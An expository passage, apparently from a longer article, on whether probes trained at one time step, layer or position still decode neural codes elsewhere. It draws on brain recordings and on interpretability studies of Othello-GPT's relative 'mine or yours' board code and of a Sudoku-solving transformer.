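A decoder trained on the first sound of a word also worked on sounds elsewhere in the word if the time since the sound's onset matched. At its peak, it accounted for 71% of the explainable variance on first sounds and 23 to 37% at other positions. The code therefore changes as a sound ages but is at least partly shared across positions. It is unclear from the paper whether the gap reflects an additional position-specific code or just a closer match between training and test sounds. All these effects are small in absolute terms. Decoding accuracy averaged 51 to 52%, where guessing gives 50%, and detecting the effects took about 50,000 sounds per person.

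Sensors outside the head can't easily distinguish a code that changes within one group of neurons from activity that travels across the brain. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from inside the cortex, made with eight electrode arrays, each 3.2 millimetres wide, as two patients attempted to speak about 20,000 sentences. A decoder for speech sounds trained one second before a sound's onset failed one second after it, even though the sound was still decodable. All eight arrays showed the same diagonal pattern of accuracy across training and test times, so the code changes even within a small patch of cortex. Successive sounds followed the same trajectory with a delay, as did successive syllables and successive words.

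Gadonneix and colleagues compare this to the position encodings of transformers, which mark each token's place in the sequence. One popular version, rotary encoding, rotates vectors by an angle that depends on their position. It rotates only the vectors that attention compares when selecting which tokens to draw on, not the residual stream, so a transformer with rotary encoding need not have a rotating state format.

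An artificial network can develop a moving code by learning to predict sound. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects*, repeated the phoneme analyses on a recurrent network, which passes a state vector from one time step to the next. The network had learned to predict the next 120 milliseconds of speech by training on 6,000 hours of unlabeled audiobooks. Decoders could identify a speech sound with more than 40% accuracy for over 200 milliseconds, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common sound, but no single decoder stayed that accurate for more than 100 milliseconds. Decoders trained on the sound spectrum showed no such movement, so the network must have acquired it in training.

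Liu and colleagues conclude from their result on word positions that partial transfer alone is not enough to show a context-invariant code, or shared format. In the network, vowel decoders transferred from one position in the word to another, as they had in the brain recordings. Decoders trained on the sound spectrum also transferred, though to a lesser extent. Over the 12 pairs of different positions, the amount of transfer in the network and in the raw sound had a correlation of 0.97. Decoders transferred better between positions where the vowels sounded more alike. In a game-playing network, the matching control is to run the same transfer test on the list of moves and see whether the same pairs of token positions do well.

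### Memories that rotate or shrink

Changing the direction that encodes a memory can protect it from new input. In *Rotational dynamics reduce interference between sensory and memory representations*, Libby and Buschman (2021) recorded neurons in the auditory cortex of mice that heard sequences of sounds. The neurons represented the current sound along one direction and the memory of a recent sound along a perpendicular one. If both used the same direction, each new sound would overwrite the memory or blend with it.

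The rotation came from a mixture of "stable" neurons, which kept their preference between sounds over time, and "switching" neurons, which reversed theirs. With one neuron of each kind, sound A might first give activity (1, 1) and sound B (−1, −1). In memory, the switching neuron has flipped, so A gives (1, −1) and B gives (−1, 1). The two codes are at right angles, and a probe with weights (1, 1) outputs zero for both memories. If all neurons respond equally strongly and a fraction f of them switch, the cosine of the angle between the codes is 1 − 2f. The rotation is 60° if a quarter of the neurons switch and 90° if half do, and the sign reverses if they all switch. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), the researchers found through modelling that this mechanism needs fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

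Neuroscientists also call a code "rotated" when it has turned by more than 90 degrees. *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory* reports that, in brain scans of people following a story, the pattern for the preceding ritual was anticorrelated with the pattern for the current one. A frozen probe would score below chance on such a code.

A network may also keep part of its code fixed while the rest changes. *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in artificial and biological neural networks* (2024) found that recurrent networks protect memories with a combination of static and dynamic codes. *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits* (Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-designed and trained recurrent networks with neural data. Such mixtures can produce a misleading transfer matrix. If half of the signal's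 squared strength lies along a fixed direction and the other half along a direction that is new at every step, the codes at any two steps are 60° apart. With a/σ = 3, a frozen probe then has an accuracy of 93% everywhere away from the diagonal, which looks much like one lasting format even though half of the code is different at each step.

The strength of a signal can also carry information. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them, so the state vector at the end of the input had to hold the whole sequence. Networks with a state of 512 or 1,024 numbers stored each position's symbol in a separate set of directions. Networks with only 48 or 64 numbers used the same direction for a symbol at every position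 and marked the position by scale, storing later symbols at a smaller scale.

Suppose a state is a single number, s₁ + 0.1·s₂, where each of the two stored symbols is +1 or −1. The four possible values are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign gives the first symbol. The second symbol is +1 for 1.1 and −0.9, so a probe with a single threshold can classify at most three of the four values correctly. Subtracting the first symbol leaves 0.1 or −0.1, and the sign of that remainder gives the second. The small networks do something similar. They output the strongest symbol, receive it back as input, remove it from the state and go on to the next.

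Csordás and colleagues checked this by replacing a symbol in the state vector and counting how often the network then repeated the altered sequence. In the networks with 64 numbers in the state vector, swapping the contents of the best set of directions for each place worked 0% of the time, while swapping symbols at the scale for that place worked 87% of the time. Linear probes and more powerful nonlinear probes trained to read the whole sequence at once failed on these networks. A transfer test would have been uninformative, because even the native probe fails. The scale-based edit also worked 94% of the time on the largest networks, whose code is linear, so its success alone does not establish that a network stores places by scale. The paper did not test transformers, and a code that has to be unpacked in order suits reciting a list better than looking up one square of a board.

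### What a fitted rotation can show

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment is the usual way to fit one rotation to many facts at once. Given vectors a₁, a₂, … at one point and their counterparts b₁, b₂, … at the other, it finds the rotation R, possibly including a reflection, that brings the aᵢ as close as possible to the bᵢ. The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UDVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the matrix M = Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ.

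A rotation cannot change the lengths of vectors or the angles between them, so two lists can line up perfectly only if these lengths and angles are the same in both. If the vectors for D5 and E5 are 70° apart at one point and 100° apart at the other, no rotation will align one pair with the other. A good alignment is evidence that the relations between the facts are preserved, unless nearly all the vectors are perpendicular to one another at both points.

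*MetaOthello* gives a clear example in Iago, a variant of Othello with the same rules but a scrambled vocabulary, in which each token stands for a different square. The researchers trained one transformer on both games and fitted a set of probes for each. The weight vectors for matching facts had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no more than chance. After alignment, the similarity was 0.98. Random weight vectors aligned in the same way reached 0.68, so the fitting alone accounts for roughly two thirds of the apparent agreement. The DelFlank variant's aligned similarity of more than 0.90 is also less impressive than it looks, because the same baseline applies.

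This comparison used the same weight vectors to fit the rotation and to score it, so the researchers ran a second test on activations from held-out games. They fitted one rotation to pairs of activations from matching Othello and Iago games, pooled over all layers and positions. They then gave the transformer new Othello games, rotated the residual stream at one layer and let the remaining layers run. When they rotated at any of the first seven layers, the network's predictions matched the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions scored −2.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing. At layer 8, the rotation worked early in the game but became less effective as the game went on. The paper attributes this to the lack of later layers, since the rotation can relabel the output but cannot redo the computation that led to it.

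This is much stronger evidence than similar weights, because the later layers could use the rotated activations. For DelFlank, the researchers also edited the board by adding the probes' weight vectors to the residual stream. Vectors from the ordinary Othello probes changed the predicted moves nearly as effectively as DelFlank's own, although their raw similarity was only 0.67. That agrees with the cosine formula, since a push 48° away from the right direction still moves the activation two thirds as far along it. The researchers made large edits at all eight layers at once, which may have hidden some of the difference.

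One rotation works for all layers and positions, which means that the Iago format is a rotated copy of the Othello format at each of them. The board's format could still vary between layers and positions. If the Othello format changed from one layer to the next and the Iago format changed with it, the same rotation would still connect the two.

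## Othello: a code that changes sign at every move

Othello-GPT's code for black and white discs reverses its sign at every move. The first probing study missed this because it fitted each linear probe to all moves at once. Nanda found it by training separate probes for Black's and White's turns and testing each on the other player's turns.

### The first linear probes

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games in which both players chose legal moves at random. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. A second copy, trained on games that never opened with C5 (one of the four possible first moves), still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

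The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% error of linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer of nonlinear units misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. The extra power of these probes could not alone explain the improvement, because they still misclassified about 26% of squares on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

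### Separate probes for Black's and White's turns

Nanda's first clue was a neuron in the layer 5 MLP. When Black was to play, it responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on the next square along the diagonal. When White was to play, it responded to the same squares with the colours exchanged. In both cases, the player to move could capture the opponent's disc by playing on the far side of it. A neuron has the same incoming weights at every token position, so this suggested that the residual stream marks discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, not as black or white.

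To test this, Nanda trained one linear probe on positions with Black to play and another on positions with White to play. Both used the residual stream after layer 6, the seventh of eight layers counted from 0, and still had to output black, white or empty. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network seemed to behave differently. At the first move, the activation vector is about 20 times as long as at any other, which could easily throw off a probe's threshold. Leaving these moves out made the task easier, but it also limits the result to the middle of the game.

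Each probe was nearly perfect on its own moves. Nanda then subtracted each probe's weights for white from its weights for black to get a single colour direction per square. The two probes' directions were nearly exact negatives of each other, so the probe for Black's turns labels black discs white and white discs black on White's turns. It worked fairly well on White's turns once Nanda swapped its black and white outputs and left the "empty" output unchanged.

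This repair is stricter than refitting a bias or a scale, because it fits nothing to the new positions. It worked less well at the corners. Corners usually stay empty until late in the game, so the probes had few corner discs to train on. A disc in a corner also can't be captured, so its colour never changes, and the network might store that colour in another way. Nanda's experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

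A full transfer matrix for "black or white" would look like a chessboard, with AUC near 1 when the training and test moves are an even number apart and near 0 when they are an odd number apart. Sampling only moves that are an even number apart, such as 10, 20, 30 and 40, would hide the change, just as badly spaced samples can hide a steadily turning code.

### Why one probe for both turns cancels

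As before, let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. If the network marks discs relative to the player to move, the activation is m + s·a·u + ε on Black's turns and m − s·a·u + ε on White's. When both turns are equally common, the average activations are

black disc: ½(m + a·u) + ½(m − a·u) = m

white disc: ½(m − a·u) + ½(m + a·u) = m

The two class averages are the same, so their difference gives a linear probe no direction to use. Training cannot find one either. When the classes are equally common, the slope of the standard training loss at zero weights is proportional to that difference, so here it is zero. Because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), zero weights minimize it.

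The cancellation is not quite complete in real games. A player who has just moved has always captured at least one disc, so black discs are slightly more common when White is to play. A linear probe can therefore predict colours a little better than chance.

A nonlinear probe can recover a disc's colour from two facts, whether the disc belongs to the player to move and whose turn it is. The disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the opponent is Black. Nanda suggested that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had learned to combine the facts this way. Both facts are available in a similar network that Baldwin (2024) trained on 5 million random games in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, where a linear probe could tell whose turn it was with more than 99% accuracy.

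### Mine and yours

The repair is to change the labels, not the probe. A disc counts as "mine" if it has the colour of the player about to move and as "yours" otherwise. In the opening F4, F5, D6, the labels of two centre squares change like this:

| After | To play | D4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays F4 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| White plays F5 | Black | black, mine | white, yours |
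| Black plays D6 | White | black, yours | black, yours |

No one captures the disc on D4, but its relative label changes at every move. The disc on E5 changes colour twice but stays "yours", because a newly captured disc belongs to the next player's opponent.

With relative labels, a single linear probe can serve both turns. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained such probes on 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000 others. They report these accuracies, in percent, at eight successive points in the network:

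| Point | Absolute colour, linear probe | Absolute colour, nonlinear probe | Mine or yours, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The scores in the first row are hard to compare because the last column probably starts one layer later than the other two. Always guessing the most common contents of each square at each move gives 61.8%, so there was little information for the two absolute-colour probes to use at that point. This is expected for the starting vectors, which contain only the latest move and its position. The 90.9% in the last column requires information about earlier moves. The main result does not depend on this mismatch, because linear probes for absolute colour stay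 at about 75% at every later point.

Other groups have obtained similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compares the two kinds of labels on a separately trained network and argues that relative labels are more natural, because the rules for legal moves refer only to one's own discs and the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 study found a linear board code even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

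*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) shows that the same colour code applies to the whole board. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 weight vectors, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents. Lee and colleagues instead learned a vector r of 52 numbers for each square and a vector f of two numbers for each of the three contents. Their probe uses a linear map to turn the activation into a matrix B and scores each combination as r·(Bf). It reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the ordinary probes.

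The vectors for a square's possible contents lie in a plane. The main axis separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the second separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. Reversing the second axis whenever it is White's turn therefore gives absolute colours for all 64 squares.

### What the 75% consisted of

An accuracy of 75% for absolute colour is little evidence that the network has even a weak linear code for black and white, because a probe could score almost as well by detecting only which squares are occupied. Over the first 59 moves of a full game, an average of 34 squares are occupied and 30 are empty. A probe that identified every occupied square and assigned each disc a colour at random would get about 30 + 17 = 47 of the 64 squares right, or 73%. Li and colleagues' linear probes on an untrained network scored about the same, 71 to 73%.

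In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured a stricter floor on the released Othello-GPT. Garg gave a classifier a summary of the moves that recorded whether anyone had played on a square, which player it was and how long ago. The summary ignored captures, so it described the board as if no disc ever changed colour. Garg used eight random positions from each of 1,000 games and kept the training and test games separate.

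| Labels | Floor without captures | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, yours, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The linear probe for absolute colour scored below the floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network computes captures. Even the best linear result in the original study, 79.6%, does not exceed this floor. The floor classifier was nonlinear, but a linear classifier given the same summary still reached 0.76. With relative labels, the linear probe covered 92% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, so the effect of captures is linearly decodable, but only in relative terms.

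Garg's nonlinear probe for absolute colour also did worse than the original ones, probably because it had only about 4,700 training positions per square. The linear probe for relative colour reached 0.99 with no more data than that. One would expect this difference if the network stores relative colour directly and a probe has to learn to combine it with the turn to get absolute colour.

### Across the game and across layers

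The 99.6% is an average over the whole game, and Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops towards the end. They suggest that the network may not compute the full board late in the game because simpler rules are enough to find the legal moves, or that it may use simpler rules because the board is hard for it to compute. As evidence that it uses simpler rules, they found that from about move 30 the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board.

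A third possibility is that the format changes during the game, and a probe trained on all moves together fits the middle better than the end. A native probe trained only on late moves would help to distinguish these cases. If it scored much better than the shared probe, that would suggest the late code differs from the earlier one.

Nanda also applied the layer 6 probe to other layers without retraining. It worked very well after layer 4 but less well after layers 3 and 7. The drops probably have different causes. The network's representation of the board is still incomplete at layer 3, so even a probe trained at that layer makes more mistakes. Probes trained after layer 7 are almost perfect, so the layer 6 probe's lower score there must reflect some change in the activations, though not necessarily a rotation.

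Baldwin found a similar pattern in the retrained network, where layers are numbered from 1. The frozen layer 6 probe matched the native probes on the early layers, but its accuracy fell clearly at layers 7 and 8. Native probes were more than 97% accurate at all layers from 5 to 8, so the board was still linearly decodable at layers 7 and 8. Baldwin suggests that the representation may change as the network computes its final prediction.

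Baldwin also tested the probes from all the other layers on layer 6, and each did better there than on the layer where it was trained. The early layers probably already use roughly the same directions, and the board state becomes easier to read along them by layer 6. Nanda and colleagues also found that the weight vectors of probes at different layers point in similar directions.

### Whether there is a second copy

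A probe finds one way to decode the board, but the network could also keep a second copy in another format. Singh and colleagues tested for this at layer 5, where a linear probe for relative labels was 99.4% accurate. A three-class probe depends only on the differences between its weight vectors, which span two directions per square. The researchers removed both directions from the activations and trained a new probe on the remaining activations. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than chance. They concluded that the linear representation of the board is unique.

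This result is lower than one would expect even if the network has no second copy. Always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time on ordinary boards, and knowing the move number allows better guesses. Removing two of 512 dimensions should not erase the move number. Scoring each class equally would lower the baseline to 33%, but a probe that could still use the move number should beat that too. The test is therefore evidence against a second linear copy, but it cannot count as proof until the exact figure is explained.

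The original failure with absolute labels (the 75% result) also makes it unlikely that the network keeps a strong second copy that is linear in absolute colours. If the network stored black and white along a direction that stayed the same at every move, the contributions from the two turns would add up instead of cancelling, and a single linear probe would have found that direction. Neither test rules out a nonlinear copy.

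### The verdict depends on the variable

If discs are labeled black or white, the code for a disc reverses direction at every move, so a frozen probe fails at the next position. The same activations contain a code that keeps its direction if each disc is instead labeled as the current player's or the opponent's. The code for whether a square is occupied is also stable, without relabeling. A transfer test can therefore give opposite results for two facts about the same square, or for two descriptions of the same disc.

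Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network. They compare it to finding a neuron that encodes the square of a distance. The code is linear in the squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation, but it seems nonlinear to someone looking for the distance itself.

The network's own components use the relative code, so the choice between the two labels for a disc is not arbitrary. Neurons in the network respond to the relative pattern with the same weights on both players' turns. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's past moves, and others only to the opponent's. Adding the relative probes' directions to the residual stream also changes the predicted moves to fit the edited board.

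New labels can also make an unstable code look stable if the researcher has too much freedom in choosing them. A researcher who could choose a separate sign for each of 59 positions could make any series of reversals disappear. The relative labels don't allow this, because the rules of the game determine whose turn it is.

Games with passes can test this rule. A player with no legal move must pass, so their opponent moves twice in a row, and the number of moves no longer determines whose turn it is. Nanda left such games out. Garg found that the released network still predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time after a pass, even though its input does not mark passes, so the network seems to track whose turn it is rather than just count moves. If the sign of the colour code depends on whose turn it is, a frozen probe with labels based on the actual player to move should still work after a pass,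 while one with labels based on odd and even moves should get the colours backwards.

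## Sudoku: one format along a whole solution

In Othello, whether a colour probe worked at the next move depended on whether researchers labelled discs by colour or by owner. Kniazev and Fijalkow also had to find the right description of the board before their probes worked on Sudoku. They then tested transfer across layers and positions in a single model, and concluded that it keeps one format from the end of the clues to the last digit. Their data support the claim that a direction stays usable throughout the solution, but their explanation for why the probes' thresholds fail is probably not the main reason.

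### A transformer trained on solving traces

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells and 27 units (nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes), and each unit must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their transformer on the steps of a solver program. The solver first fills all cells that have only one candidate (a digit not yet in the cell's row, column or box). If there are none, it looks for a digit that fits in only one cell of some unit. If that fails too, it guesses in a cell with the fewest candidates and backtracks when the guess leads to a contradiction.

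Each placement, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5, is a single token. A trace lists the clues in this form, then a token that marks their end, then the solver's placements, with extra tokens where a guess begins or fails. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of the same depth and width on different placement orders. One that learned to fill cells from top left to bottom right solved 7.2% of puzzles completely, while one that learned a solver's order solved 87.2%.

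Kniazev and Fijalkow's model has 8 layers and a residual stream of 576 numbers. After training on 2.7 million puzzles, it filled 98.4% of cells correctly and solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles without a mistake.

### Units instead of cells

Probes that predict which digit a cell contains reached only about 80% accuracy at the marker, even though the input lists every clue. Probes that predict whether a digit is a candidate in a cell did much better. At layers 4 to 6, they were right about all nine digits for nearly every cell.

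The weights of these candidate probes suggested why. For a given digit at layer 6, the probes for two cells had a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared one unit (a row, column or box), about 0.65 if they shared two, and close to zero if they shared none. These are almost exactly the values we would expect if each cell's direction were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for its row, column and box. Two such sums have a similarity of 1/3 if they share one term and 2/3 if they share two.

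Kniazev and Fijalkow therefore used their 243 unit probes, which test whether a digit is present in a given row, column or box. At the marker, these probes had perfect exact match in the middle layers, with no drop at layer 8. The unit facts also explain the poor result for cell contents, because they do not determine what is in a cell. A row, a column and a box can each contain a 5 while the cell where they meet is empty.

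### Layers 4 to 7 share a format

The unit probes from layers 4 to 7 had near-perfect exact match when applied unchanged to one another's layers. This test is demanding because a sizeable rotation or offset shift between layers would lower exact match considerably.

Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed at all later layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow describe a sharp transition at layer 4, where the representation of the units first appears. Even when tested on the layer they were trained on, the early probes do not decode the unit facts reliably, so their failure at later layers does not show that layers 1 to 3 use a different format.

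The transition may also be less sharp than it looks. If the share of correct answers rose from 90% to 99.9% between two layers, exact match over 27 units would jump from 6% to 97%. Scoring the layer matrix by AUC would show whether the early directions already carry part of the state. Refitting the biases at each test layer would show whether shifted thresholds contribute to the failures.

### Exact match collapses but AUC does not

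To test transfer across positions, Kniazev and Fijalkow grouped the steps after the marker by the number of cells still empty. As the grid filled, the exact match of the frozen probes fell steadily towards zero, but their average AUC stayed at about 1.0 at layers 4 to 7. At layer 8, the average AUC dipped to about 0.98 partway through the solution.

The paper defines exact match in two ways. The main text requires the right answer for one digit in all 27 units, while a figure caption refers to a match within one unit, which involves nine digits. A near-zero exact match therefore implies a different share of wrong answers under each definition. If errors were independent, an exact match of 1% would mean that 84% of the answers are right under the first definition and 60% under the second.

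Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the fall to the decision threshold. As the grid fills, nearly every digit appears in nearly every unit, but the probes keep the biases they learned on much emptier boards. A digit is a candidate in about 40% of cases at first and in about 10% after 30 steps.

Those two figures probably refer to single cells, where a digit must be missing from three units at once to be a candidate. The change for units is easy to count because each placement adds a digit to one row, one column and one box. Most puzzles in what appears to be the same collection have 23 to 26 clues, according to the dataset-sharing site OpenML (2022). With 24 clues, 72 of the 243 combinations of digit and unit (30%) are present at the marker. The share rises to 67% after 30 correct placements and 100% in a finished grid.

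### One direction and two thresholds

A small example shows how far base rates can explain the fall. Suppose activations are 8 along some direction when a unit contains a 7, and 2 when it does not. A probe trained at the marker puts its threshold halfway between, at 5. The table compares this threshold with one at 1.

| Situation | Units with a 7 | Units without | Position with a 7 | Position without | Right answers, threshold 5 | Right answers, threshold 1 |
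|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the marker | 9 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 27 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
| Later, activations unchanged | 18 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 27 of 27 | 18 of 27 |
| Later, everything 4 lower | 18 | 9 | 4 | −2 | 9 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

AUC is 1 in every row. The share of units with a 7 doubles from the first row to the second, but the old threshold still produces no errors. It fails only when the activations shift.

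Base rates affect the best threshold when the two classes overlap, because moving the threshold then reduces one type of error but increases the other. The unit probes made almost no errors of either type at the marker, so if each class's scores had stayed where they were, the old threshold would have kept working however common each class became. The scores must therefore have moved, as in the third row.

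The squared error supports the same conclusion. At layer 8 it came close to 1 by the end of the solutions, which is possible only if nearly all the predicted probabilities are at the wrong extreme. A change in base rates could not cause such large errors in probes that separated the classes so well at the marker.

Base rates can still make a shift more damaging. Suppose the shift causes a probe to misclassify 5% of the units that contain a digit and none of those that lack it. Exact match is then 63% when 9 units contain the digit, but 25% when all 27 do.

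The steady decline also suggests that the scores may shift because part of the activation changes as the grid fills. If the main cause were instead the difference between the marker, which is always the same token, and the tokens after it, exact match should drop abruptly at the first placement. Puzzles in the collection have only 19 to 31 clues, so the fullness of the grid varies little at the marker, and training a probe there does little to make its scores independent of fullness. Plotting the average scores for present and missing digits separately at each step would test this explanation.

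### What an AUC near 1 leaves open

AUC needs negative cases, and these run out as the grid fills. When k cells are empty, only 3k of the 243 combinations of digit and unit are missing.

With one cell left to fill, the 1,280 test puzzles still contain 3,840 negative cases, or about 16 per probe. That is too few to judge an individual probe, but the average over the 243 probes should be fairly reliable until the last few cells. Error bars and the number of negative cases at each step would show where the results stop being informative.

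A more serious gap is that AUC could miss a large rotation when facts are this easy to decode. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions, an exact match of 99% over 27 units requires a signal strength a/σ of about 3.4. By the cosine formula, the direction could then rotate by 57° before AUC fell below 0.995, which is hard to distinguish from 1.0 on a graph.

Exact match would reveal such a rotation if the researchers first refitted the 243 biases at each step. It would return to 99% if the direction were unchanged, but reach only about 39% after a rotation of 57°. Exact match with refitted biases is therefore the most useful missing measurement, ideally alongside native probes from the same steps. Testing probes trained late in the solution at the marker would also help.

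### Whether the network uses these directions

To test whether the model relies on the unit directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took the activations for 300 boards at the marker and one step later, after the model had placed a digit d in a cell. For that cell's row, column and box, they measured how far each activation lay along the probe direction for d, then moved the marker activation by the difference. This edit makes d look already present in all three units, so placing it in the cell would be illegal.

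Before the edit, that placement was the model's top prediction, with an average logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of 16.8. The edit lowered the logit by up to 25, depending on the layer, and in the middle layers it changed the top prediction in more than 99% of cases. Where the effect was largest, the new prediction was still a legal move on the original board about three-quarters of the time. At most about 40% of the 729 possible placements are legal at that stage, so the edit did not simply make the model's predictions random.

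Edits at the three earliest points in the network also lowered the logit by 9 to 15, although the unit facts are not yet reliably decodable there, so some of the effect may have another cause. The donor activation comes from the token that places d in the cell, and an early edit may copy traces of that token. Comparing the results with edits of the same size along random directions would help separate these effects.

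The experiment also makes edits only at the marker. The donor values come from one step later, which is slight evidence that these two neighbouring steps share a format. The experiment does not test the rest of the solution. Repeating it with 40, 20 and 10 cells left, using the directions learned at the marker, would show whether the network continues to use them.

Kniazev and Fijalkow provide some indirect evidence about later steps. They found 91 neurons in the last layer's MLP that each activate when a particular cell has a single candidate left. They took 1,000 boards with two such cells and, for the cell the model was about to fill, replaced its neuron's activation with that neuron's average. The probability of the correct placement in that cell fell by 0.59, while the logit of the correct placement in the other cell rose slightly.

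These boards probably come from many stages of the solutions, because cells with one candidate arise throughout. For one neuron to work at all these stages, the pattern that activates it must keep roughly the same form. But that pattern may not lie along the unit probes' directions. The neurons could also use a combination of activations in which the offset shift cancels out, which would explain why a fixed bias works for them but not for the probes.

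### Other networks and harder puzzles

All these results come from one model trained on one type of puzzle, which Kniazev and Fijalkow list as a limitation. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, give some reason for caution. They studied a recurrent Sudoku network that revises its answer for the whole grid over 16 steps instead of writing one digit at a time. After the last step, linear probes detected violations of the row, column and box rules with about 88% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions from the activations affected the answers no more than removing random directions did.

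The two studies do not contradict each other, because they probed different facts and edited the activations in different ways. Rodrigues and Kang also trained separate probes for each step, so their results do not show whether the recurrent network keeps one format. Researchers could test how general the Sudoku result is by training several transformers with different sizes and random starting weights, some on traces without backtracking, and computing both transfer matrices for each.

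A format that is stable on ordinary inputs may also become harder to read on unusual ones. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studies a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The model's signal for the taxi's current intersection became much weaker on rides that had lasted at least 60 moves and were still at least 20 moves from the goal, which was true of only 0.1% of ordinary cases. Noise grew with the length of the ride, and the model sometimes made illegal moves as a result. The closest equivalent in Sudoku would be a very hard puzzle with many failed guesses. Kniazev and Fijalkow cut their traces at 250 tokens, which removed the ends of the longest 0.9%.

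Backtracking may need a separate test even on ordinary puzzles. In one example, the model guessed a 5 in column 7, reached a contradiction and went back to the earlier board. At the token that opened the next guess, a frozen probe indicated that 5 was no longer a candidate in column 7, although the rules still allowed it. The probe was correct again after the next placement. The network may briefly mark a digit it has just ruled out, or the probe's scores may shift at that type of token. Scoring the tokens that open a guess separately, with a refitted bias, would help distinguish these explanations.

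## Transfer across layers

In the Sudoku model, probes trained on any one of layers 4 to 7 also worked on activations from the other three, although each layer has its own weights. Larger language models also keep some facts in a similar format over many layers. However, the direction that represents a fact often changes a great deal over the full depth of a network.

### Why neighbouring layers agree

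Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so if layer 3 writes a fact along a direction u, a probe along u can still detect it at layer 9 unless a layer in between interferes.

To change the format by turning a signal of length a by 90°, a layer has to cancel the old signal and write the new one. It does this by adding a vector of length 1.41a that depends on the encoded fact.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would give a network that computes the same function, so no direction is special in itself. But the rotation would have to be the same at every layer, because each layer passes its input on. Directions from two layers of one network are therefore comparable, unlike directions from two separately trained networks. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction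 accuracy after researchers deleted or swapped adjacent layers. That would be surprising if each layer needed its input in its own format.

### What breaks the agreement

Later layers can make a fact harder to decode without cancelling it. Suppose the signal along u is three times as strong as the noise, and the next ten layers add unrelated material that triples the noise. The accuracy of a probe along u then falls from 99.9% to 84%. A native probe also loses accuracy, unless it can use other coordinates to subtract the new noise.

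Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that the average length of residual stream activations increases with depth. Each layer rescales the stream before using it, so a component that stays the same length makes up a smaller share of the input to later layers. A component of length 1 makes up 10% of a stream of length 10 but only 2.5% of one of length 40.

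The average activation can also shift from one layer to the next. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that layers may learn to add vectors that are far from zero on average.

A layer may also write the fact again in a new direction. The effect on a frozen probe then depends on whether the old signal is still there. In this example, v is perpendicular to u:

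| What later layers do | Difference between the classes | Cosine with u | Signal left for the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | proportional to a·u | 1 | a |
| Add a signal 2a along v | proportional to a·u + 2a·v | 0.45 | a |
| Add the same signal and cancel the old one | proportional to 2a·v | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the encoding direction has turned by 63°, but the old probe works as well as it did before. The cosine between two layers' directions can therefore make transfer look worse than it is.

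### A missing fact or a moved one

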